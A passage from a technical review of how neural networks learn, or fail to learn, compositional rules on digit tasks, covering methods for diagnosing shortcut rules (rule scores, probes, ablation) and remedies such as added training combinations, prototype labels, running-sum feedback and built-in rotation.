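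After training on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, the networks reached a median accuracy of at least 90% on sums of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits each. Networks that wrote the same running totals but used other position codes failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits. Writing running totals was therefore not enough for sums of that size, and the networks also needed information about which digits to combine.

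Writing out the steps also helps with multiplication. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer on data with a balanced number of carries. Three runs without written working reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while training with it reached 100% in 13,000 training steps.

Transformers can sometimes learn a digit rule without written-out working, although such working helped greatly with long sums and products. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes networks that are given a number below 1,000 and output a requested digit of its form in another base, from 2 to 30. They gave the answer directly and were right 99.83% of the time on unseen combinations of number and base.

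*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that neural networks can learn to add exactly under narrow conditions. The proof covers extremely wide networks with two layers, which behave like kernel models. They train on separate rules for small groups of bits, such as how to add two bits or pass on a carry, rather than on complete sums. For two ten-bit numbers, 40 training examples are enough. A program then applies the average of many such networks repeatedly and rounds the result after each step. With enough networks, the answer is exactly right with high probability. The networks learn each rule from data, but the researchers decide in advance how to divide addition into those rules.

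## How the failure is detected and measured

Zhao and colleagues found the splicing errors in sorting by examining the networks' answers as well as their accuracy. Wrong answers are evidence about the rule that produced them. A researcher can find out which rule a network follows by comparing its answers with those that specific rules would give, on inputs where the rules disagree.

### Scoring candidate rules

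The researcher first lists the candidates: the intended rule and every partial rule that fits all or most of the planned training data. A short program applies each rule to every possible input and picks out the conflict cases, which stay out of training. After training, the researcher collects the network's answers $h(x)$ on a test set $T$ and calculates the share of them that each rule $g$ predicts:

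$$A_g(T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} [h(x) = g(x)].$$

The bracket is 1 when the network and the rule give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For the intended rule, $A_g$ is ordinary accuracy. The other shares come from the same answers, so they require no further testing.

The first steps, like the shortcut counts for sums, need only the rules and the list of digit combinations. They also show in advance which held-out pairs will be uninformative, as 0 and 8 were in the addition example.

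The table shows the results of the procedure for the larger-digit task with ascending training pairs. Each entry is the accuracy of a network that follows the rule exactly. As before, the two columns for reversed pairs separate pairs that are new only in order from pairs with a digit in a new position.

| Rule | Ascending (45 pairs) | Reversed, familiar positions (28) | Reversed, new position (17) |
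|---|---|---|---|
| Larger digit (intended) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right-hand digit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Lookup | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| End digits | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Threshold | 78% | 79% | 76% |
| Either digit at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

"Lookup" is the memorising network from an earlier section. It answers a new pair with the most common answer among training pairs that share a digit in the same position. No training pair shares a digit in the same position with 9 then 0, and the table counts that answer as wrong. "End digits" means treating 9 as always larger and 0 as always smaller, and otherwise reporting the right-hand digit. "Threshold" means reporting the right-hand digit if it is 5 or more, and otherwise the left-hand digit.

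The gap between ordinary and held-out accuracy does not show which rule a network has learned. The gap is 100 points for both the right-hand rule, which is simple, and the lookup, which is a list. Their wrong answers differ, however. On the eight pairs in which a digit from 1 to 8 is followed by 0, the right-hand rule always gives 0, which the lookup never does. The threshold rule has almost no gap but is wrong on 20 of the 90 pairs.

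No network will match a rule perfectly, because it will misread some digits. A network that followed the right-hand rule and misread digits at LeNet-5's rate of 0.8% would match the rule on about 99% of images. If no candidate rule predicts nearly all of a network's answers, the list of candidates is incomplete or the network combines several rules. Researchers should therefore report the share of answers that the candidate rules leave unexplained.

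Contrast pairs serve the same purpose for written numbers. The two numbers in a pair differ in a single digit, so they are conflict cases for any rule that ignores that digit.

### What 0%, chance and 50% mean

In the larger-digit task, chance is 10% for a network that guesses among all ten digits and 50% for one that picks at random between the two digits it sees. If each of the 28 pairs appeared once, a network picking between the two digits would score 0% about once in 268 million tries, while one guessing among ten digits would do so about 5% of the time. The rule scores show that the network wasn't guessing among ten digits either, because such guesses would match the right-hand digit on all 28 pairs only once in $10^{28}$ tries.

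Scores below chance usually point to a definite bias, as they did in the pointer task. A score near 50% is harder to interpret because it can come from guessing or, as in the majority-vote task, from a fixed rule. For example, a network that answers 9 whenever it sees a 9 and otherwise gives the right-hand digit scores 53% on the 17 pairs with a new position. An average of 50% can also occur when the network learns the intended rule in half the training runs and learns to give the right-hand digit in the other half.

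To detect that last case, researchers need to show the score of each run. *Complexity Induction* (2026) reports 80 runs of one experiment in which a network classified coloured shapes, with red circles and yellow triangles held out. With modified training labels, average accuracy was 70.8% on the red circles and 56.7% on the yellow triangles. But held-out accuracy ranged from below 10% to above 90% depending only on the random starting weights, so a single run could have given almost any result. With ordinary labels, every run scored zero on the held-out shapes, although accuracy on the ten training combinations was above 99%.

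Researchers should also report the rule scores for each run. If one run matches the right-hand rule on 98% of the reversed pairs and another on 2%, the average of 50% describes neither run. They should also say how many runs failed to fit the training data and how they handled those runs.

### An equal choice between cues

A network may learn one rule rather than another because the training data support it better, or because it is easier for that type of network to learn. To separate these explanations, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, 2021) built training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well.

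Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, each numbered from 1 to 3. The training set contains only images whose colour and shape have the same number, and that number is the label. In a grid of colours against shapes, these images lie on the diagonal. A network can get a perfect training score from either cue alone. An off-diagonal image, such as one with colour 1 and shape 2, shows which cue the network has learned, because colour gives the answer 1 and shape gives 2.

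With $K$ cues of $L$ values each, Scimeca and colleagues calculate one accuracy per cue over all combinations:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k].$$

A network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and exactly $1/L$ for every other cue, because each other cue matches the colour in $1/L$ of the combinations. With three values, that is 33.3%, the same as random guessing, even though the network consistently follows colour.

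Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a residual network and a Vision Transformer on pictures of simple shapes, using ten different starting points. The cues were colour, shape, size and orientation, with three values each. All three networks relied mainly on colour, with accuracies near 100%. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues stayed at 33.3%, which is chance level for three values. The residual network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, the networks relied mainly on size.

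On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age. But none of these cues explained the perfect scores on the diagonal images, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a cue nobody had labelled. Like the rule scores, per-cue accuracies can therefore identify only the candidates that a researcher thought of.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute networks' preference for some cues over others to simplicity. Cues with shorter descriptions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so training is more likely to find one. The team's estimates of each cue's complexity correlated well with the order of preference.

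The design is easy to adapt to digits, as in the following illustration, which is not a published experiment. A network trains on the ten pairs of identical digits, from (0, 0) to (9, 9), and has to report the digit. Five rules fit the training data perfectly: report the left digit, the right digit, the larger, the smaller or the average. On the test pair (3, 7), an answer of 3 means left or smaller, 7 means right or larger, and 5 means the average. The reversed pair, (7, 3), then separates left from smaller and right from larger. Such a test would show whether a type of network tends to rely on one position or on a comparison when the training data favour neither.

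### Familiar backgrounds in new pairings

A network can fail a held-out test because it relied on a cue that no longer works, or because the test contains something unfamiliar. Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2026), tested these two causes separately, using images of MNIST digits as black silhouettes on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of $N$ background photographs, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone.

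The first test used the familiar backgrounds but reassigned the sets to different digits, so a background that had always appeared with 3 might now appear behind 8s. Only the pairing was new. The second test used backgrounds absent from training, which broke the link with the label but also introduced unfamiliar images.

For the reshuffled test, Hidayat reports a background-follow rate, the share of answers that match the digit paired with the background in training. This is the rule score $A_g$ for the rule of always answering with that digit. With few backgrounds per digit, the follow rate of a small convolutional network was near 100%. With eight per digit, it was 26.9%, and accuracy was 71.3%. The network could classify the silhouettes, since one trained without backgrounds scored about 94%.

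Averaging the predictions of eight separately trained networks raised accuracy to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate to 16.3%. These two numbers add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if every image is a conflict case. At least 4.7% of the images must have had a background whose old digit was also the correct answer. A random reassignment of ten sets leaves one in its old place on average, which probably explains the overlap. In that case, a network that ignored backgrounds would still have a follow rate of about 10%. A designer can avoid this by requiring every set to move.

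With four backgrounds per digit, eight networks averaged 42.1% on reshuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on new ones. The reshuffled backgrounds lowered accuracy more, presumably because the networks had learned to associate each one with a specific digit, which was now wrong. Testing only on new backgrounds would have underestimated how much the networks relied on backgrounds.

Hidayat points out that the follow rate detects only one kind of error, since a network may use the background without giving that background's old digit as its answer. The rate for the averaged predictions also doesn't show whether the individual networks relied less on backgrounds or whether averaging cancelled out their errors.

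In the larger-digit task, the 28 reversed pairs with familiar positions correspond to the reshuffled backgrounds, and the 17 reversed pairs with a new position correspond to the new backgrounds.

### Confusion matrices and per-digit accuracy

A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each correct answer and one column for each answer the network gave. The diagonal counts the answers the network got right. Misread handwriting produces high counts in a few other cells, such as the one for 4s that the network read as 9s. But if the network follows a partial rule and reports the right-hand digit on reversed pairs, every answer is smaller than the correct one, so all the counts fall on one side of the diagonal. When the correct answer is 7, for example, the wrong answers spread evenly over 0 to 6.

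The confusion matrix doesn't show which input led to each answer. On reversed pairs, "report the right-hand digit" and "report the smaller digit" produce identical matrices. It is often more useful to show the accuracy for each ordered pair in a ten-by-ten grid, with the left digit as the row and the right digit as the column. The network fails in one triangle of the grid if order is the problem, and in one row if a digit was missing from the left in training. Isolated failures suggest memorisation.

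Measuring per-digit accuracy requires a system that outputs the digits as well as the final answer, as DeepProbLog does. A confusion matrix for those digits can then reveal a reasoning shortcut that is not visible in the sums. If a network consistently read 4 as 6 and 6 as 4, all the examples of those two digits would fall in two cells off the diagonal. But perfect per-digit accuracy does not show that the network used both digits.

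### Linear probes

Most networks output only a final answer, so researchers look for the digits in the network's internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations, for example to predict the left-hand digit, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to recover the digit with a weighted sum.

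Even when a probe can recover the digit from a network, the network may fail to use it in a new combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained residual networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as the digit and its colour in coloured MNIST, and varied how many combinations appeared in training. When training included 25% to 75% of the combinations, probes recovered the individual properties with 100% accuracy across their datasets, but the networks got only 60% to 80% of the unseen combinations right.

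The researchers gave the probes an advantage by training them on every combination, including those absent from the networks' training data. A better test for the larger-digit task would be to train a probe for the left-hand digit on ascending pairs and then apply it to reversed ones. If the probe failed, that would mean that how the network represents a 7 on the left depends on the digit beside it.

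A successful probe may not show that the network has learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, probes recovered two hidden values almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained copy of their network.

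Kutluozen and colleagues propose three stricter tests. One reverses the probe and predicts the activations from the hidden values. If $f(x)$ stands for the activations and $z(x)$ for the hidden values, such as the two digits, the score is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x)\|^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. A score near 1 means that the hidden values account for most of the variation in the activations. In the simulation, an untrained network scored about 0.2. Networks 1,024 units wide scored 0.78 after ordinary training and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights, although the ordinary probe was perfect for both.

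Another test checks whether the main directions of variation line up with the hidden values, and the last checks whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. Low scores rule out a representation in which the hidden values dominate and combine linearly, but high scores do not prove that one exists. For digits, even a low score would need careful interpretation. Kutluozen and colleagues note that a network can encode a quantity faithfully along a curve and still score low. Differences in handwriting would also lower the reverse score.

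### Similarity of representations

A network that has learned a rule that ignores order may still represent 3 then 7 differently from 7 then 3. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) reports this kind of difference in a related task. Tao gave 16 language models lists of number rules, such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Each problem appeared with its rules in 50 different orders, none of which changed the answer, but the models' representations differed with the order.

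Tao averaged the internal representations for each order, then divided the spread between these averages by the spread among different problems in the same order. More accurate models separated the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.73 for two-step problems and 0.62 for three-step problems. The three-step correlation became inconclusive after adjustment for model size. These correlations between models don't show that separating the orders improves accuracy, but they do show that distinct representations of two orderings are no evidence that a network will answer them differently.

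Similarity measures can indicate that two networks found different solutions, as they did for the slow and fast learners in the pointer task, but they cannot identify either solution. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a measure more directly related to composition, called homomorphism error. It measures how well a network's representations preserve the compositional structure of its inputs, regardless of the network's task score.

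### Causal ablation

Probes and similarity measures can find information that the network never uses, so researchers use ablation to test whether a part of the network affects its answers. They disable that part, often by replacing its activations with their average, and check whether the answers change. In a related method, they copy activations from one input into another. For the pair 3 then 7, they could replace the activations for the 3 with those for an 8. If the answer changes from 7 to 8, the network is comparing the digits. If it stays at 7, the network probably doesn't use the left-hand digit. The replacement has to be larger than 7 to create a conflict case, because a 5 would leave the answer at 7 whether or not the network used the left-hand digit.

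In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) used such methods to find out how a small transformer composes functions it has just seen. Each problem shows some symbols with their colours and some examples of functions that rearrange them. If B is blue and D is pink, "B S D" might produce pink, blue, pink. The transformer must then apply S to other symbols. It solved 94% of 2,000 new problems.

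Tang and colleagues disabled all but one attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) and measured how much of the behaviour remained. They repeated this along the chain and isolated a small group of heads that works in three stages. The first stage records the function's output as positions, here third, first, third. The next attaches the new symbols to those positions, and the last reads the symbols out in the recorded order. They confirmed this account by editing activations and predicting how the output would change. Because these heads store positions rather than particular colours, they work for any symbols.

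Ablation can miss a part's role, because networks often contain several parts that do the same job. If a researcher disables one and nothing changes, another may have taken over. Tang and colleagues found such duplication in their transformer, so they describe a group of heads that is sufficient for the behaviour but not the only one involved. They found the same mechanism in a second model with different settings, but their evidence is limited to a few small transformers and one artificial task.

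### A perfect held-out score without object features

The methods described so far are for finding the causes of failure. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis instead examined a network that succeeded. Each input was a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, with one red or blue shape on a black canvas surrounded by white space. An extra input told the network how to transform the shape. The Translate task was to move it six pixels left or up, and the Rotate task was to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees.

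Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations per task. Training used four of them. Of the other four, three differed from a training combination in only one property, and one differed from every training combination in at least two. The shape's size and position varied at random, as did the canvas size. An answer counted as correct only if every pixel was right.

The researchers compared six designs of similar size, with ten runs each: a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network, a transformer, an existing network built to separate a scene into objects, and two networks of their own. Their own networks produce the output by copying pixels from the input, and the last layer shows where each copied pixel came from. The first (APN) selects a source for each output pixel separately. The second (APLN) can only rearrange whole rows and columns, which suits translation.

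| Network | Translate, one property away | Translate, two properties away |
|---|---|---|
| APLN (rows and columns) | 100% | 100% |
| APN (single pixels) | About 80% | Slightly lower |
| Transformer | About 40% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | At most 10% | 0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | At most 10% | 0% |
| Object-based network | 1.3% | 0% |

No network generalised meaningfully in the Rotate task. The two pixel-copying designs solved part of the nearer test, and versions with up to 80 million parameters did only slightly better.

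The wrong answers were more informative than the scores. On the nearer Translate test, nearly all the convolutional network's errors showed the correct shape in the wrong place. The network had moved each kind of object in the direction paired with it in training. This is a partial rule in the sense of the digit tasks, because it chooses the action based on the object and ignores the instruction.

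Dimitriadis and Samothrakis sorted the object-based network's errors by type, which serves as a confusion matrix for picture outputs. On the nearer Translate test, the shape and its placement were both wrong in 67% of the outputs, the shape alone in 12%, and the placement alone in 18%. On the nearer Rotate test, the network most often applied the right rotation to the wrong shape (53%). In each task, one action was three times as common in training as the other, and the network got it right more than twice as often, which suggests that it had learned how frequent each action was.

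The researchers then inspected the copying layer of their own networks. A network that had learned to find and move the object should displace the coloured pixels by the right amount and leave the canvas alone. They measured the average squared deviation from this ideal, separately for object and canvas pixels, and divided it by the value for randomly shuffled pixels. A hand-written program that finds and moves the object scores zero on both measures in the Translate task.

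In most cases, the networks moved the object pixels correctly, but their score for canvas pixels was around half that of random shuffling. The APLN had moved whole rows and columns, including the canvas in them. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that it never learned to distinguish an object from its surroundings, and that its perfect score came from the restriction they had built in.

The evidence from the canvas pixels is weaker than it looks because all black pixels are the same, so copying one from elsewhere on the canvas produces the same picture as leaving it in place. Training therefore does not penalize a network for moving the canvas, even if the network represents the object in an earlier layer. The Rotate result is more convincing, but each task had its own network. The failure in Rotate therefore shows that the design works only for some tasks and does not directly show what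 the Translate network had learned.

### Whether held-out success is enough

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis argue that held-out accuracy alone can't establish that a network has learned to compose. They also want the network to succeed on several kinds of task and to contain a modest number of distinct features that it can recombine like symbols. In their view, many published successes happened because researchers built the solution into the network or chose tasks that did not require composition. They cite a well-known transformer by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, which they suggest merely learned the distribution its tasks came from.

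A simple example with digits supports them. Suppose a designer builds a network that processes each digit separately and adds the two results before doing anything else, so that swapping the digits never changes its answer. If it fits the ascending pairs of the larger-digit task, it will also be right on all 45 reversed pairs, which were in effect already in its training set. If the same design learns right minus left from ascending pairs, it will get the sign wrong on all 45 reversed pairs. Its perfect score on the first task reflects a choice by the designer that happened to suit the task, much as whole rows and columns suited translation.

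The opposing argument begins with the larger-digit task, which has only 90 possible pairs. On this view, answering all of them correctly in new handwriting proves that a network computes the larger digit, whatever researchers find inside it. Whether the ability came from the data or the designer doesn't affect this claim, since every network has some built-in bias and none could generalise without one. The argument also draws on Hupkes and colleagues' point that a network which is right outside its training data must have built its answers from parts of some kind.

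There is also evidence that networks with high accuracy on unseen combinations tend to have additive representations. Uselis and colleagues measured how closely the representation of each combination matched a sum of one part per property, such as one for the digit and one for the colour. Both this fit and accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of training combinations. With more than 75% of the combinations in training, the sum explained over 80% of the variance, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of their image collections. They also proved that if the sum is exact and its parts are sufficiently independent, two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to classify every other combination correctly.

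Tang and colleagues' transformer is of the type that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis criticise, yet it contains a mechanism that handles positions and symbols separately. This contradicts the suggestion that such transformers succeed without compositional structure. Lake is an author of both the original work and the later analysis, but the interventions are specific enough for others to check. The objection about the task distribution still stands, because the same rules generated the training and test problems.

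Evidence from inside a network would be a poor replacement for held-out tests. Probes can find every digit in a network that fails. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* makes a similar point with word2vec, whose representations of words have compositional structure even though the system is just a lookup table with one entry per word. In Dimitriadis and Samothrakis's study, the best evidence against the successful design is its failure on a second held-out test. A perfect score on the conflict cases is enough to support a claim about the 90 pairs, but to claim that a type of network can learn to compare or combine digits in general, researchers need a second task in which the same built-in bias would give the wrong answer, such as right minus left for a network that ignores order.

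## What makes networks learn the full rule

Researchers have tried to correct shortcut learning by adding digit combinations to the training data, labelling a few digits, giving feedback on intermediate steps and building part of the rule into the network. A remedy can also show what caused a failure. If a network misidentifies digits only because its training data don't rule out the error, adding the right digit pair should correct it. If the error remains, at least part of the cause must be the training method or the network's design.

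### Adding combinations

MNIST-Half is a version of MNIST-Addition with only the digits 0 to 4. As in DeepProbLog, the system has a built-in addition rule and gets only the sums as labels. The original training set has four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. To get these right, a network must read 0 and 1 correctly, but it could read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both wrong readings and leaves only the correct one.

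In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) added sums step by step and measured what percentage of digits each system identified correctly. Their own method, MatLP, writes logical rules as matrices. NeurASP passes the network's outputs to a logic solver, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) assign each statement a degree of truth. The percentages are averages over ten runs, each with 10,000 training samples.

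| Case | Sums added to the original four | Possible readings | MatLP | NeurASP | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

About 41% of MNIST's test images of 0 to 4 show a 0 or a 1, so a network that reads only those two digits correctly scores about 41%. This explains the scores in Case 1, where MatLP and NeurASP almost certainly learned a wrong reading in nearly every run. Adding the one sum that removes the ambiguity also removed most of NeurASP's errors, which supports the idea that its absence caused them.

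Ambiguous data can't explain the other systems' results. Even in Case 1, a network that reads each image separately and fits all the sums must get 0s and 1s right. LTN scored 19.1%, which is exactly the share of 0s and what a network would score by calling every image a 0. DeepProbLog got almost nothing right, even in Case 5. Better data did not help either system. They may not have fitted the training sums at all, since each run made only five passes through the data.

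MatLP's results also show that a unique solution can be hard to find. The sums 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 add no information once 0 + 2 is in the training set, but MatLP's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 99.5% when they were included. Takemura and Inoue describe this as gradual improvement, but an average of 68.3% could also mean that about half the runs succeeded and the rest stayed at 41%. The paper's example rule for a sum of 5 is also puzzling. It accepts only a 2 followed by a 3, which would identify both digits and should have made Case 1 easy.

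Training on more pairs is not always better. Suppose a system trains on sums of all ten digits, but every pair has one even and one odd digit. That covers half of the 100 ordered pairs, yet a network could read every even digit as one too high and every odd digit as one too low and still get every training sum right. Nine pairs are enough if they combine 1 with each of the other digits. To keep those sums right, a network that read 1 as 0 would have to read 9 as 10, and one that read 1 as 2 would have to read 0 as −1. Neither 10 nor −1 is a digit.

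Some answers are too coarse to identify the digits, whichever pairs are used for training. Takemura and Inoue also trained systems on the remainder after dividing the sum by a number $k$ from 2 to 10. With $k = 5$, the digits 2 and 7 always have the same effect, so a network can swap them without changing the answer. Even with $k = 10$, where the answer is the last digit of the sum, shifting every digit by five gives the right answer for all 100 pairs. The researchers used up to 25,600 training examples, and every system struggled when $k$ was between 2 and 5.

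Uselis and colleagues studied networks without a built-in rule, varying the number of images and the number of combinations separately. The networks lost between 27% and 95% in accuracy on unseen combinations of visual properties. More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when each property could take more values, even though the dataset stayed the same size. Their proof about two combinations per value assumes additive representations, so a designer can't use it to determine how many digit pairs an untrained network needs.

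### Labelling a few digits

A designer can also teach the network the digits directly by labelling some images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled just one image of each digit. They tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, another version of MNIST-Addition with a restricted set of digit pairs.

The network turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$. For each digit $c$, the list for its labelled image serves as a prototype, $m_c$. (With several labelled images, the prototype is their average.) The probability that a new image shows digit $c$ depends on its distance from each prototype:

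$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\lVert z - m_{j} \rVert^2}}.$$

The system then trains on the sums as usual. The labelled 4 is meant to influence how the network classifies every similar image. In an ordinary network, labels on a few images don't directly affect how the rest are classified.

Adding prototypes raised DeepProbLog's accuracy at identifying digits from 8% to 97%. Three other systems rose from between 3% and 13% to between 95% and 98%. The labels alone did not account for these gains. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead used the labelled images, along with more than 150 altered copies, to pretrain ordinary networks, accuracy was between 33% and 64%.

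They also tried older remedies on the same task, scoring each from 0 to 1 with a measure that averages over the ten digits. Labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training data gave DeepProbLog a score of only 0.01. If it had read those two digits reliably, the score would have been far higher, so it apparently failed even on the digits with labels. Labels can therefore remove an ambiguity in principle without changing what the network learns. A penalty that encourages the network to use all the digits also scored 0.01 by itself. Together, the two remedies reached 0.96, the same as prototypes. Another system, trained with semantic loss, scored only 0.31 with both remedies but 0.98 with prototypes.

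Prototypes need very few labels, but they rely on images of the same digit ending up close together, which is a mild assumption for MNIST. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that when this assumption holds, one label per digit rules out as many wrong readings as labelling every image. Their results got worse as they left more digits unlabelled. The method still needs the addition rule, and the scores measure how well it identifies digits, not how well it adds unfamiliar pairs.

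### Feedback on running sums

Multiplication is a harder test because the network has to learn the rule as well. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a two-layer network got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. A twelve-layer network did no better.

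The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in between. To see why those are harder, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and write $a_i$ and $b_j$ for the digits of the two factors. The product's digit $c_k$ comes from

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

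where $r_k$ is the carry and $r_{-1}$ is zero. For 12 × 34, the running sums $\hat c_0$, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are 8, 10 and 4, which give the product 408. A middle digit depends on many products of digit pairs, and through the carry on all the pairs below it.

Bai and colleagues found this quantity by studying a network that got every test product right. They first trained it with written-out working, then removed the working a little at a time until only the question and answer remained. A linear probe recovered the running sums from this network's activations much more accurately than from the ordinary network's.

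They then tested whether the running sum was what the ordinary network lacked. They attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads and added a second term to the training objective,

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{sum}},$$

where $L_{\text{sum}}$ is the average squared error of the readouts' predictions of $\hat c_k$ and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this addition, the same two-layer design reached 99%, without any written-out working.

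This is strong evidence that the small transformer could represent multiplication all along and that ordinary training failed to find suitable weights. It is weaker evidence that the model needed feedback on running sums in particular. Feedback on some other intermediate quantity might have worked too, which a control experiment could check. Scale may also matter more than the twelve-layer result suggests, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after training on the task.

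The designer must calculate every running sum for every training example, which requires knowing the full multiplication method. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is specific to this task. Almost all of the 1,000 test problems were new, because there are tens of millions of pairs of four-digit numbers. But they came from the same distribution as the training data, so the 99% score doesn't show how the network would handle a kind of problem withheld from training.

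Bai and colleagues attribute the original failure to long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart in the input. Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

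The grid makes the task much easier because it already contains every product of two digits, so the network only has to learn how to move them into the right column and carry. The network also received the correct next state of the grid as feedback, which is even more detailed than a running sum. But the grid and the feedback were not sufficient. Five other designs, including transformers, learned to predict single steps perfectly from the same grid but fell to 0% on longer numbers, because their errors built up when they repeated the step. Wei's result shows that a different layout can remove the problem of distance, but distance may still have hurt the transformers that had to read the digits in a row.

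### Building rotation into the network

The network in *BRo-JEPA* (Jha, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sees one MNIST digit and an operation, such as +3, and has to give the resulting digit, counting on from 0 after 9. For an 8 and +3, the answer is 1. Training used only +1 and −1, and the test used everything from ±2 to ±9. (Two of these sixteen operations are not really new, because −9 has the same effect as +1 and +9 the same effect as −1.)

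Jha and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with JEPA networks, which predict the internal representation of another image, here one that shows the correct answer. A separate classifier then identifies the digit from that prediction. In the standard versions of both types, the code for each operation was a multiple of the code for +1, so the code for +3 was three times the code for +1.

All these standard networks got 97% to 99% of the answers right for +1 and −1, but only 1% to 5% for the other operations, where guessing would give 10%. A network that adds 1 for any positive operation and subtracts 1 for any negative one would get 0% on those other operations. A plot of one classifier's activations suggested that it had learned a similar rule, since the activations separated the operations by sign but not by size.

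But the JEPA networks could apply +1 repeatedly. One of them was right 99.3% of the time when it reached the answer in single steps, and 3.5% of the time when it received the whole operation at once. It had learned what +1 does and was missing only the fact that +3 means applying +1 three times.

BRo-JEPA builds that link into the network. It splits the representation of the image into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the operation. If $R(\theta)$ is the rotation for +1, then

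$$R(\theta)^k = R(k\theta),$$

so +3 is always the same as three steps of +1. The best version scored 99.44% on the unseen operations, the same as on +1 and −1.

The network could also learn the number ten in training, without the designers supplying it. In that version, the angles started at random values, and training moved them to multiples of 36 degrees, so that ten steps of +1 returned each point to its starting place. Using many angles made the network more reliable, because a single angle could settle on 72 degrees. Five steps would then complete the circle, and 3 and 8 would land on the same point.

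Rotation alone was not enough either. When Jha and colleagues added it to ordinary classifiers, accuracy on unseen operations was at most 54.5%. A classifier only has to give the right label after a single step, so a 3 that has moved one step doesn't have to land where a 4 begins. The JEPA objective requires this match, which allows steps to be chained around the circle.

A penalty can replace much of the built-in structure. Jha and colleagues kept the standard JEPA network but penalised it whenever +3 gave a different result from three steps of +1. This raised accuracy to 94.0% and 92.9% with two image encoders. The comparison is not quite fair, because the penalty uses the larger operations during training, although the network is not shown their answers. With 26 handwritten letters in place of digits, accuracy with the penalty was lower, at 83.5% and 73.1%, while BRo-JEPA reached 94.4%.

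*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* uses a more general structure. Each layer holds a library of small components and selects a few of them for each image, instead of applying one fixed set of weights to every input. The network was trained to reconstruct single MNIST digits and then tested on reconstructing blends of several. In the hardest tests, its error was roughly a tenth that of standard autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it.

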